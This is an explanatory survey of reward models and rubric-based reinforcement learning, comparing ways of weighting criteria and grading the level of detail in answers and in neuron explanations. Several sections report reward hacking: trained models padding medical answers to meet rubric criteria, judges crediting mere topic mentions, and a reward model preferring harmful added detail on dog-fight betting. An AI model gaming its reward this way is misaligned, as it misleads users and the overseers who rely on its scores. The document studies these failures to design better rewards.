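The verbosity scale runs from the most concise response possible to one that is "lengthy, wordy, and/or extensive with extra details". Because of the "and/or", a long, vague answer with hardly any detail falls at the same end as one with too much. Missing details lower the correctness score instead, since a response gets full marks there only if it leaves out no necessary details. A developer with all five ratings would therefore still not know whether an explanation had the right amount of detail.

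A fixed weight on verbosity also can't suit every reader and question. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, addressed this by letting the weights depend on context. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as using a small neural network to combine the separate scores. They object that the network needs extra training data and that its layers make it hard to see how much each attribute counts. When they tried the same approach on their own safety scores, it reached 86.0% accuracy, hardly more than the 85.5% from weighting every score equally.

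### Newer ways to choose the weights

Li and colleagues propose choosing weights without further training. They used ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping people by race or gender. A large Llama model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. The researchers noticed that the more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less often people preferred the response that scored higher on it, with correlations from −0.84 to −0.96.

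ENCORE measures the spread of each rule's ratings by their entropy, H = −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of responses that received each rating. It then gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/τ), with τ = 2 by default. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small one leaves only the rules with the lowest entropy.

A reliable rule can have higher entropy than a useless one, though. A rule that gives 5 to every preferred response and 1 to every rejected one is a perfect guide, with an entropy of 0.69. A rule that gives 5 to a random 90% of responses and spreads the rest evenly over the other four ratings is useless, but its entropy is only 0.46. If these were the only two rules, ENCORE would give the perfect one 47% of the weight and the useless one 53%. Li and colleagues prove that a useless rule ends up with almost no weight in ordinary training, but the proof depends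 on the rule failing to rate better responses higher, not on how widely its ratings are spread.

The correlations suggest that such cases were rare among the ten safety rules, but they could be more common with explanations. Good explanations range from one sentence to several pages, so ratings for detail would vary widely even if every rating were accurate, and ENCORE would therefore give detail less weight. A conciseness scale on which nearly everything scores 5, as in the picture study, would get one of the highest weights despite barely distinguishing one explanation from another.

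In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) present VL-MDR, a reward model that chooses the dimensions as well as the weights when grading answers to questions about pictures. It uses the picture and the question to pick the three most relevant of 21 dimensions, such as object counting or geometry, and then scores the answer. The reward is Σ αₖ·σ(sₖ), where sₖ is the answer's score on dimension k, αₖ is that dimension's weight, and σ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. The weights of the three chosen dimensions add up to 1, and the other 18 get zero weight. The weights don't depend on the answer, so an answer can't raise its reward by changing them.

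The table shows how often, in per cent, each method picked the preferred answer. The ENCORE figures come from the safety part of RewardBench, and the VL-MDR figures from VL-RewardBench, a similar test with pictures. For each ENCORE row, the researchers started from a different existing reward model.

| Comparison | One score | Several scores, equal weights | Several scores, the method's weights |
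| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENCORE, starting from Skywork | 82.7 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| ENCORE, starting from FsfairX | 79.3 | 77.7 | 83.1 |
| VL-MDR, same training data | 64.6 | – | 70.8 |
| VL-MDR against Skywork-VL, a published model | 73.0 | – | 73.1 |

In the FsfairX row, several scores with equal weights did worse than a single score, so having several scores isn't enough by itself. In the Skywork row, most of ENCORE's advantage over equal weights came from one of the five safety tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

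ENCORE was also trained on richer data than the single-score models, which learned from people's choices between two responses. ENCORE's scores came from ten ratings of each response by a much larger model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's ratings and not from keeping the attributes separate. A fairer comparison would train a single-score model on the average of the same ten ratings.

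Chen and colleagues' experiments separate these influences better, because every version in the third row was trained on the same 200,000 pairs. When they kept the 21 scores and the selection step but removed the labels showing which answer was better on each dimension, accuracy was still 68.7%, which preserved about two thirds of the gain over a single score. Replacing the 21 dimensions with seven broad ones gave 67.1%, and using all 21 without the selection step gave 69.8%. Accuracy was highest with three dimensions per question and fell as the model used more.

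The last row is nearly a tie, with a difference of about one pair in 1,250. But if each of the benchmark's three categories counts equally, VL-MDR leads by 71.8% to 68.8%. It was better on reasoning (69.1% against 60.9%) and worse on hallucination (75.2% against 79.8%), and the benchmark has many more questions about hallucination. The overall accuracy is itself a weighted sum, so the size of VL-MDR's apparent lead depends on the weights.

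### What ordinary reward models register

A reward model that returns one score may still represent several qualities internally. To find out, Huo and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict a response's label, such as "succinct" or "verbose", from the internal values the model uses to compute its score. If the classifier does well on new responses, those values carry information about the labelled quality. The researchers tested harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes, and no reward model ranked near the top on all six.

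The high scores for complexity may reflect how rare expert-level responses are. In the easy version of the test, with two labels, 11 of the 35 models scored exactly 90.9%. These models may have labeled every response "basic", which would work well because 87% of the responses in the training data had that label. Many models also had identical scores for verbosity, at 82.2%.

The hard version has three labels, which are less imbalanced. On it, reward models with 8 billion parameters scored 57–62% on complexity and 61–70% on verbosity, while the two general Llama models of that size scored 55–56% and 54–62%. Training on preferences therefore seems to add only a little information about complexity and perhaps somewhat more about verbosity.

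The method also can't show whether the reward model uses the information. A model's internal values could encode that an answer is verbose, but this might have no effect on the answer's score, or lower it. For example, ArmoRM combines many scores and FsfairX has one, yet their results on the hard version are identical for all six qualities. ArmoRM's developers built it on FsfairX, so the classifiers probably received much the same internal values from both. The matching results therefore don't show whether ArmoRM's weights improve its choices.

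Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a language model. For every quality, reward models that did better on the test produced language models that did better on that quality, with correlations above 0.8. But the reward models came from only two base models and differed mainly in how much data they had seen, so more data could have improved both the test scores and the language models without one causing the other.

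It also isn't clear whether more or less complexity counted as better. The instructions to the evaluators favoured whichever response was easier to understand. In a published example, however, a human annotator preferred the more complex response because it gave deeper insight into how cells release calcium. A single label for "better" is hard to apply to complexity because some readers want more of it and others want less.

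### Whether any test isolates level of detail

ENCORE's test used only safety rules, VL-MDR's dimensions mostly name skills and subjects, and HelpSteer's scales mix detail with wordiness and difficulty. So the gains over single-score models don't show that separate scores handle detail better.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing detail on its own, although they compare reward models with one another rather than comparing a single score with several. They had GPT-4o edit pairs of responses, changing one of 15 attributes at a time, including verbosity, complexity and informativeness. GPT-4o first identified the words relevant to the attribute, then rewrote the response around them to make the preferred response worse or the other one better. The researchers counted how often each kind of change reversed the reward model's preference.

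In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the winning response avoids the question. When GPT-4o expanded the losing response with details about how to spot a dog likely to win, its reward rose, and one version scored higher than the winning response. The reward model seems to have rewarded detail that made the answer more harmful, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

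The changes also went well beyond one attribute. On the two datasets with short responses, the average rewrite altered the equivalent of more than 60% of the words. GPT-4o rewrote each response only once, whereas the vagueness experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues used a second rewrite to cancel side effects. Asking GPT-4o to make a response better or worse on verbosity also assumes that either more or less verbosity is better.

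A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same ratings, one with a single score and one with several, and compare them on pairs of explanations that differ only in detail. In some pairs the extra detail would help the reader, and in others it would get in the way. If the model with several scores did better on both kinds of pair, that would be evidence that separate scores help in judging the level of detail. A model that had only learned to reward or penalize detail would do well on just one kind.

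## Training on rubrics: what happens to detail and length

The reward models in the previous section mostly judged every answer on the same qualities. A rubric can be more specific because someone can write one for each question, listing what a good answer should contain. Developers now use rubrics to train language models on questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. In several experiments, this training made the models write much longer answers that met more of the rubric's criteria, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the answers from before training.

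### From a checklist to an update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward in four steps:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge can check on its own. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
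3. An LLM judge assesses each answer against the rubric, and its verdicts become one reward per answer.
4. The optimiser subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

For the third step, Gunjal and colleagues compare two methods. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the reward is

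r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

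The single rating did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctor-written rubrics, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over a judge with no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

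GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern for the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but that gain was only 7%.

### Why extra material pays

Suppose a developer writes a rubric for the question of why the car left the road at the icy bend:

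- says that there was ice on the bend (essential, 1.0);
- gives the highest speed at which a car could hold the bend on that ice (essential, 1.0);
- gives the car's speed (important, 0.7);
- describes the car (optional, 0.3);
- says where the driver was going (optional, 0.3).

The last two criteria are poor, but a model writing a rubric from a padded reference answer could easily produce them. The developer might then add a pitfall criterion, "leaves out facts that have no bearing on the accident", with a weight of 0.9. The table shows the reward for three answers with and without this criterion.

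| Answer | Reward without the pitfall criterion | Reward with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed: ice, speed and limit | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Padded: the same, plus the blue car and the dentist's appointment | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Padded, with the limit missing | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The padded answer gets full marks if the rubric has no pitfall criterion. Adding one puts the detailed answer ahead, but only because the criterion is worth 0.9 points and the padding can earn only 0.6. If the rubric had four optional criteria of this kind instead of two, a padded answer that met all four would score 0.81 and the detailed answer 0.75. The pitfall criterion is also all-or-nothing, so an answer that already has one irrelevant fact loses nothing more by adding ten.

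Real rubrics mostly reward additions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or require something to be absent held 8.6%. In HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easy to list what an answer should contain but hard to list all the ways it could be bloated, tangential or subtly false.

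They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical questions with rubrics of this kind. After training, its answers met 42.5% of the criteria that reward presence, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the other criteria, down from 51.6%. The answers grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Three leading models compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised scores for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered them for conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

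The judges who worked without the rubric still had instructions to score conciseness and relevance, so their preference for the untrained model partly reflects those instructions. The link between length and satisfied criteria is also only a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Longer answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, but no more of the others. This is consistent with the rubric encouraging length but doesn't establish that it did.

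### Credit for being on the right topic

A rubric with specific criteria should discourage vagueness, but this depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured how often all three leading models disagreed with the training judge about criteria it had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

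In 21.1% of 53,447 such mistaken credits, the judge had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, not whether it made the required claim. In another 17.9%, the judge had inferred a claim the answer never stated. A judge like this might accept "the state of the road" as a mention of ice, so the long, vague answer about the accident could collect points meant for definite facts. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the proportions due to each cause were nearly the same.

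### Charging for padding

The obvious fix for a rubric without penalties is to add some. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this and several alternatives in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same small model and collection of medical rubrics. In one version, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. In another, they raised the weights of the criteria that require something to be absent.

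They also designed a new reward, FORK, which treats the weighted sum as recall and balances it against precision. The terms here apply to the content of one answer, not to the range of cases an explanation covers. Recall is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets. Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. With P for precision and R for recall, the reward is

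F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches them to the criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that help meet it, so four sentences that repeat the same fact get a quarter of a point each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer.

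Suppose the rubric for the accident had only the three criteria about ice, limit and speed. A weighted sum would then give full marks to both the detailed and the padded answer, so it would not penalize padding. Under FORK with β = 1, the detailed answer still scores 1 because it is a single sentence that meets the criteria. The padded answer has a second sentence that matches no criterion, so its precision is 0.5 and its reward is 0.67.

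The table shows the results on medical questions. All values except length are percentages. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length (characters) | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Sum with two added criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
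| Sum with heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 |
| Sum with new criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 |
| One overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

Adding the two criteria shortened answers by only 8%, and putting heavier weights on existing criteria shortened them by 1%. The same two qualities had a much larger effect when Ryu and colleagues asked the judge which sentences were necessary and correct, and combined the share of such sentences with recall in the same way as FORK. The average length then fell to 4,312 characters.

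The way the optimiser compares answers probably explains much of this. A criterion that every answer fails lowers all their rewards equally, so subtracting the average reward cancels its effect. Once all 16 answers contain some padding, a yes-or-no criterion against padding can no longer favour the least padded one, but a score based on the share of necessary sentences still can. The added criteria may also have had little weight. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified had about 26 criteria each, so two more of equal weight would make up about 7% of the total.

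FORK reduced coverage somewhat, but with β = 1.25 recall was 35.8%, about the same as the weighted sum's, and answers were still less than half as long. On science questions, the weighted sum lengthened answers much less, from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and with FORK they were 3,038 characters long.

The win rates are less reliable than the lengths because they depend on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues changed those instructions, FORK's win rate on the medical questions rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. The win rate of a variant that wrote new precision criteria throughout training rose from 14.3% to 65.2%.

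Lamparth and colleagues found that a plain length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate. FORK should be safer because it also checks whether each sentence is correct. Compared with the weighted sums, it improved factual correctness, conciseness, completeness, relevance and safety. These measures don't include confidence, which Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking, along with length and sycophancy, whenever someone corrects a bias.

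A more basic limit is that FORK uses the rubric to decide what is necessary. With the original five criteria for the accident, the sentence about the blue car and the dentist would match two of them and probably count as necessary, so the padded answer would get full marks again. If an answer explained that black ice is hard to see and no criterion covered visibility, FORK would count that useful detail as padding. Necessity is also hard to judge even with a good rubric. The judge's verdicts on necessity had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 on factual correctness.

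### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to scoring answers with a weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the most important point make up the loss with minor ones. In one example, a model trained on a weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

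In the main experiment, training on weighted sums raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on what the researchers call *appropriateness* fell from 54.1 to 26.0. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, and kept those criteria out of training. An LLM judge applied both sets of criteria.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward. This gives better evidence about cause than a correlation between length and score, because each edit makes one kind of change. The middle column shows the effect when they grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it.

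| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so only larger changes mean much. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by over seven points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by almost nothing. This is nearly the opposite of the general reward models' preference for vague answers, since a specific name raised the reward and a broad topic did not. But the name came with no analysis, so it explained little.

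The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It multiplies the verdicts in a group together, then multiplies the result by the group's total weight, so missing one criterion loses the credit for the whole group. If the other two criteria in a group of three have independent chances of 0.5 and 0.4 of being met, meeting the third adds, on average, only 0.2 of the group's weight. Under a weighted sum, meeting it would add its own full weight regardless of the others. ProRubric also gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, the judge reads one description of the whole group and returns one verdict.

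In the accident example, we could group the ice, the limit and the speed under the cause, and the car and the destination under the background. The score of the padded answer that omits the limit would then fall from 0.70 to 0.18. The padded answer that includes the limit would still get full marks, since grouping doesn't penalise additions. A failure clause against burying the cause in irrelevant facts could lower that answer's score to 0.18 too.

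ProRubric raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the HealthBench score to 35.0. Grouping the criteria without rewording them or adding failure clauses recovered a third of the loss in appropriateness, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. Excess length was therefore more a symptom than the problem itself, which an evaluator that measured only length would have missed.

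Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the loss to rubrics leaving too many faults unmentioned. The way the criteria combine probably matters too, because changing it helped considerably without adding any new faults to the rubric. But most of the loss remained after grouping, and failure clauses do add new penalties, so their explanation probably also holds.

ProRubric's appropriateness score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection, without any reward, ended with an appropriateness score above 54.1 and a similar HealthBench score (35.1 against ProRubric's 34.7 in the main comparison). It scored lower than ProRubric on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, and slightly lower on average over seven benchmarks. The damage from weighted sums also varied by subject. Two LLM judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained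 model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue. They disagreed in science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

### One group of criteria at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They train on one class at a time instead of combining all the criteria, and the reward at each stage is the weighted average of the criteria in that class. They aim to keep easy gains in completeness from hiding failures in accuracy.

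The method, ARL-RR, beat the usual weighted sum on HealthBench at all four model sizes:

| Model | Weighted sum | ARL-RR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

These are averages over five training runs, so the gains are probably not luck. Lan and colleagues' explanation for them is less convincing. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a reward averaged over several classes varies less from answer to answer than the reward for any single class. In their data, the variance was 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. They argue that less variation makes it harder to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones during training. But their optimiser, like the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, so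 halving every reward would cut the variance to a quarter without changing the update. A smaller spread matters only if noise makes up a larger share of it, and the theorem doesn't show that.

The HealthBench score is also a measure of rubric coverage, which rose in the earlier experiments while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gains therefore don't establish whether ARL-RR reduces padding. The stage on communication quality might reduce it, but a stage on completeness encourages added material. The order of the stages affected the results.

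### Treating criteria like exam questions

Two answers that meet equally weighted criteria get the same sum even if one met an easy criterion and the other a hard one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing to separate them. Their approach, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), assumes that every answer has a single hidden quality z. The probability that the answer meets a criterion is

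P = Φ(a(z − b))

where b is the criterion's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network estimates a and b from the text of the question and the criterion. The reward is the most probable value of z, given all the verdicts and a starting assumption that quality follows a bell curve centred on zero.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the easiest criterion gets a reward of about −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets about −0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both answers a third.

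With a small Qwen model, RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. On the hardest medical and science criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each version had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly be chance. The method may be most useful for saving money, since it can choose the most informative criteria to check. With half as many checks, its average score was within 0.1 points of the weighted sum's with full checking.

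RRT doesn't prevent padding, though. Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting one more criterion always raises the reward, all else being equal, so adding an irrelevant fact still raises it if a criterion calls for that fact. They also assume that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. This is doubtful for a rubric that includes both thoroughness and brevity, since the two often conflict.

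### Equal weights without equal influence

Two criteria with the same weight may still have different influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that return a graded score for each criterion. They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the difference between its average score for answers that meet it and its average score for answers that don't. Suppose a judge gives an answer +8 if it states the car's speed and −8 if it doesn't, but only +2 or −2 for whether everything in the answer is necessary. The gains are 16 and 4, so stating the speed has four times the influence. Criteria about the right level of detail are often ambiguous, and a judge that is unsure about them could give them small gains and therefore very little influence.

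Rescaling the scores to make every gain equal usually made the rankings less accurate, though it seems the natural fix. Fan and colleagues counted how often a judge ranked a whole group of answers correctly, with answers that truly meet more criteria placed first. When they rescaled the judge's raw scores, this rate fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Across three kinds of score and both datasets, it fell in five of six comparisons. This is partly because a small gain often means the judge can barely tell whether the answer meets the criterion, so stretching those scores also magnifies their errors.

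They propose clipping instead, which estimates a typical high and low score for each group of answers and limits scores to that range, so no single criterion can dominate a comparison. It ranked answers better than the other methods they tested. But they defined the correct order only by how many criteria each answer meets, so if the rubric rewards padding, a more accurate ranking will favour padded answers more reliably.

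### Whether one number is the problem

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on rubrics and concludes that scalar rewards are "structurally inadequate" for training modern language models. It relies partly on a 2025 result by Gupta and colleagues, which it summarizes as showing that for any finite, fixed set of evaluation criteria, there is a true reward function that those criteria completely fail to capture.

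That result is about rubrics. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria can sort answers into at most 1,024 patterns of verdicts, and it can't distinguish two answers with the same pattern, however different they are to a reader. Keeping the ten verdicts separate doesn't help, because the information was lost when the judge checked the answer. A reward model that takes the whole answer as input doesn't have this limit, even though it returns one number. Elsewhere, the survey cites the same result as evidence that fixed rubrics have difficulty approximating complex rewards.

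The survey also cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that training goes wrong when a reward model can't distinguish excellent answers from good ones. This serious problem concerns the accuracy of the scores, not their number, so a rubric that missed the same differences would have it too.

Most rubric methods still train on one number. The weighted sum, the single rating, FORK, ProRubric and RRT each give an answer one reward, and ARL-RR gives it one reward at each stage. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate for longer than most. A judge compares every pair of answers on each criterion, which gives each answer a win rate per criterion, and the reward depends on how close those rates are to the best in the group. This method averaged 63.0 over four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for a weighted average of the same win rates, though the judge used in training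 also graded the benchmarks. Both versions end in a single number, so the improvement came from a better rule for combining the criteria.

In some experiments, giving one overall judgement worked better than judging each criterion separately. A single rating did best in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the criteria did. Ryu and colleagues tested a single overall preference, which produced short answers with a high win rate, although the answers covered less of the rubric.

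In the survey's defense, a rubric doesn't have to stay fixed, because developers can write new criteria for each question and add more when a model finds a loophole. Gupta's result doesn't strictly apply to rubrics that change this way, but when Ryu and colleagues tested one such method, its answers still averaged 8,736 characters.

A better reply is that separate verdicts can show which part of an answer earned the reward. When the padded answer about the accident gets an above-average reward, ordinary training makes the sentences about the ice and the blue car both more likely. Chen and colleagues describe methods that assign credit more finely. SRaR links each criterion to the reasoning step that met it, and RTT estimates which tokens met it. Either could reward the sentence about the ice without rewarding the one about the car, provided that the rubric doesn't list the car. A single score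 for the whole answer can't do this. So the survey's claim is defensible when the whole answer gets one reward, but the developer still has to decide which details deserve credit.

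## Counting the cases an explanation covers

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks write short descriptions, such as "pictures of pets", of what activates one small part of a network. A description that is too general covers inputs that leave the part inactive, and one that is too specific misses inputs that activate it. An evaluator can count both kinds of mistake, and so doesn't have to know in advance how much detail the description should have.

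A neural network contains many units called neurons. For each input, such as a picture or a piece of text, a neuron computes a number called its activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly. Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers also train *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for every input, so researchers can grade explanations of both in the same way.

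The explanation is meant to describe which inputs activate the neuron. To grade it, an evaluator needs a set of inputs and must know whether each one activates the neuron and whether the explanation applies to it.

### A neuron that responds to pets

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the first three and inactive for the rest, so the correct explanation is "pet".

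For picture i, let aᵢ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be 1 if the explanation applies and 0 otherwise. Then Σaᵢcᵢ is the number of pictures that the explanation correctly covers, and we can define four measures:

- Precision = Σaᵢcᵢ / Σcᵢ, the share of the covered pictures that activate the neuron;
- Recall = Σaᵢcᵢ / Σaᵢ, the share of the activating pictures that the explanation covers;
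- Intersection over union (IoU) = Σaᵢcᵢ / (Σaᵢ + Σcᵢ − Σaᵢcᵢ), the correctly covered pictures as a share of all pictures that activate the neuron, fit the explanation or both;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which works out as 2Σaᵢcᵢ / (Σaᵢ + Σcᵢ).

| Explanation | Pictures covered | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
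| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, because they cover all three activating pictures. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, because none of them covers a picture that leaves the neuron inactive. An evaluator therefore needs both measures to single out "pet", which is the only explanation with a perfect IoU or F1. IoU and F1 always rank explanations in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

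Yablo's pigeon example has the same structure. "It pecks at scarlet things" has perfect precision but misses the crimson card, while "it pecks at coloured things" has perfect recall but wrongly includes the green card.

The correct explanation gets the highest IoU, but the ranking of the incorrect ones depends on which pictures are in the collection. With all six pictures, "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.50. If we remove the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" wrongly covers only the bear, and its IoU rises to 0.75, above that of "dog". Real neurons may have no perfect explanation available, so the choice of inputs can determine whether the highest-scoring explanation is too broad or too narrow.

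Real activations are also rarely just 0 or 1. To calculate these four measures, researchers have to choose a cut-off, for example by counting the highest 5% of activations as active. This discards the difference between a weak response and a strong one. Pearson's correlation keeps it:

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐσ_c)

Here n is the number of inputs, ā and c̄ are the averages of a and c, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. With the six pictures, the correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because that explanation applies to every picture, which makes σ_c zero. If we add six pictures of empty landscapes, which don't activate the neuron, the correlation for "animal" becomes 0.58.

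Checking how each study defines precision and recall helps when comparing results, because some researchers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept rather than the concept as a prediction about the neuron. This swaps the two measures, so an explanation with high precision under one paper's definitions may have high recall under another's.

### Deleting and adding labels

Studies of neurons have used many other measures, often without giving a reason. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of these measures with two checks that each start from a correct explanation and a list of the inputs it covers.

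The *missing labels test* deletes each input from the list with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates an explanation that is too general. The score should fall in both tests.

The researchers rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001. They used real neurons from vision and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly. To pass, a measure had to fall for more than 90% of the real neurons and more than 90% of the simulated neurons in both tests.

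Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall, which evaluators plot by varying how sure they must be that the explanation applies. The table shows how often some measures' scores fell for real neurons.

| Measure | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
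| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

The result for recall follows from its definition, since covering more inputs can't reduce the share of activating inputs that an explanation covers. Precision fell for about half of the neurons in the missing labels test because random deletion removes roughly the same fraction of correct and incorrect labels, so any change in precision is mostly due to chance.

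### Why rare activations defeat most measures

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the neuron agree, can be high even for a poor explanation because most neurons are inactive on most inputs.

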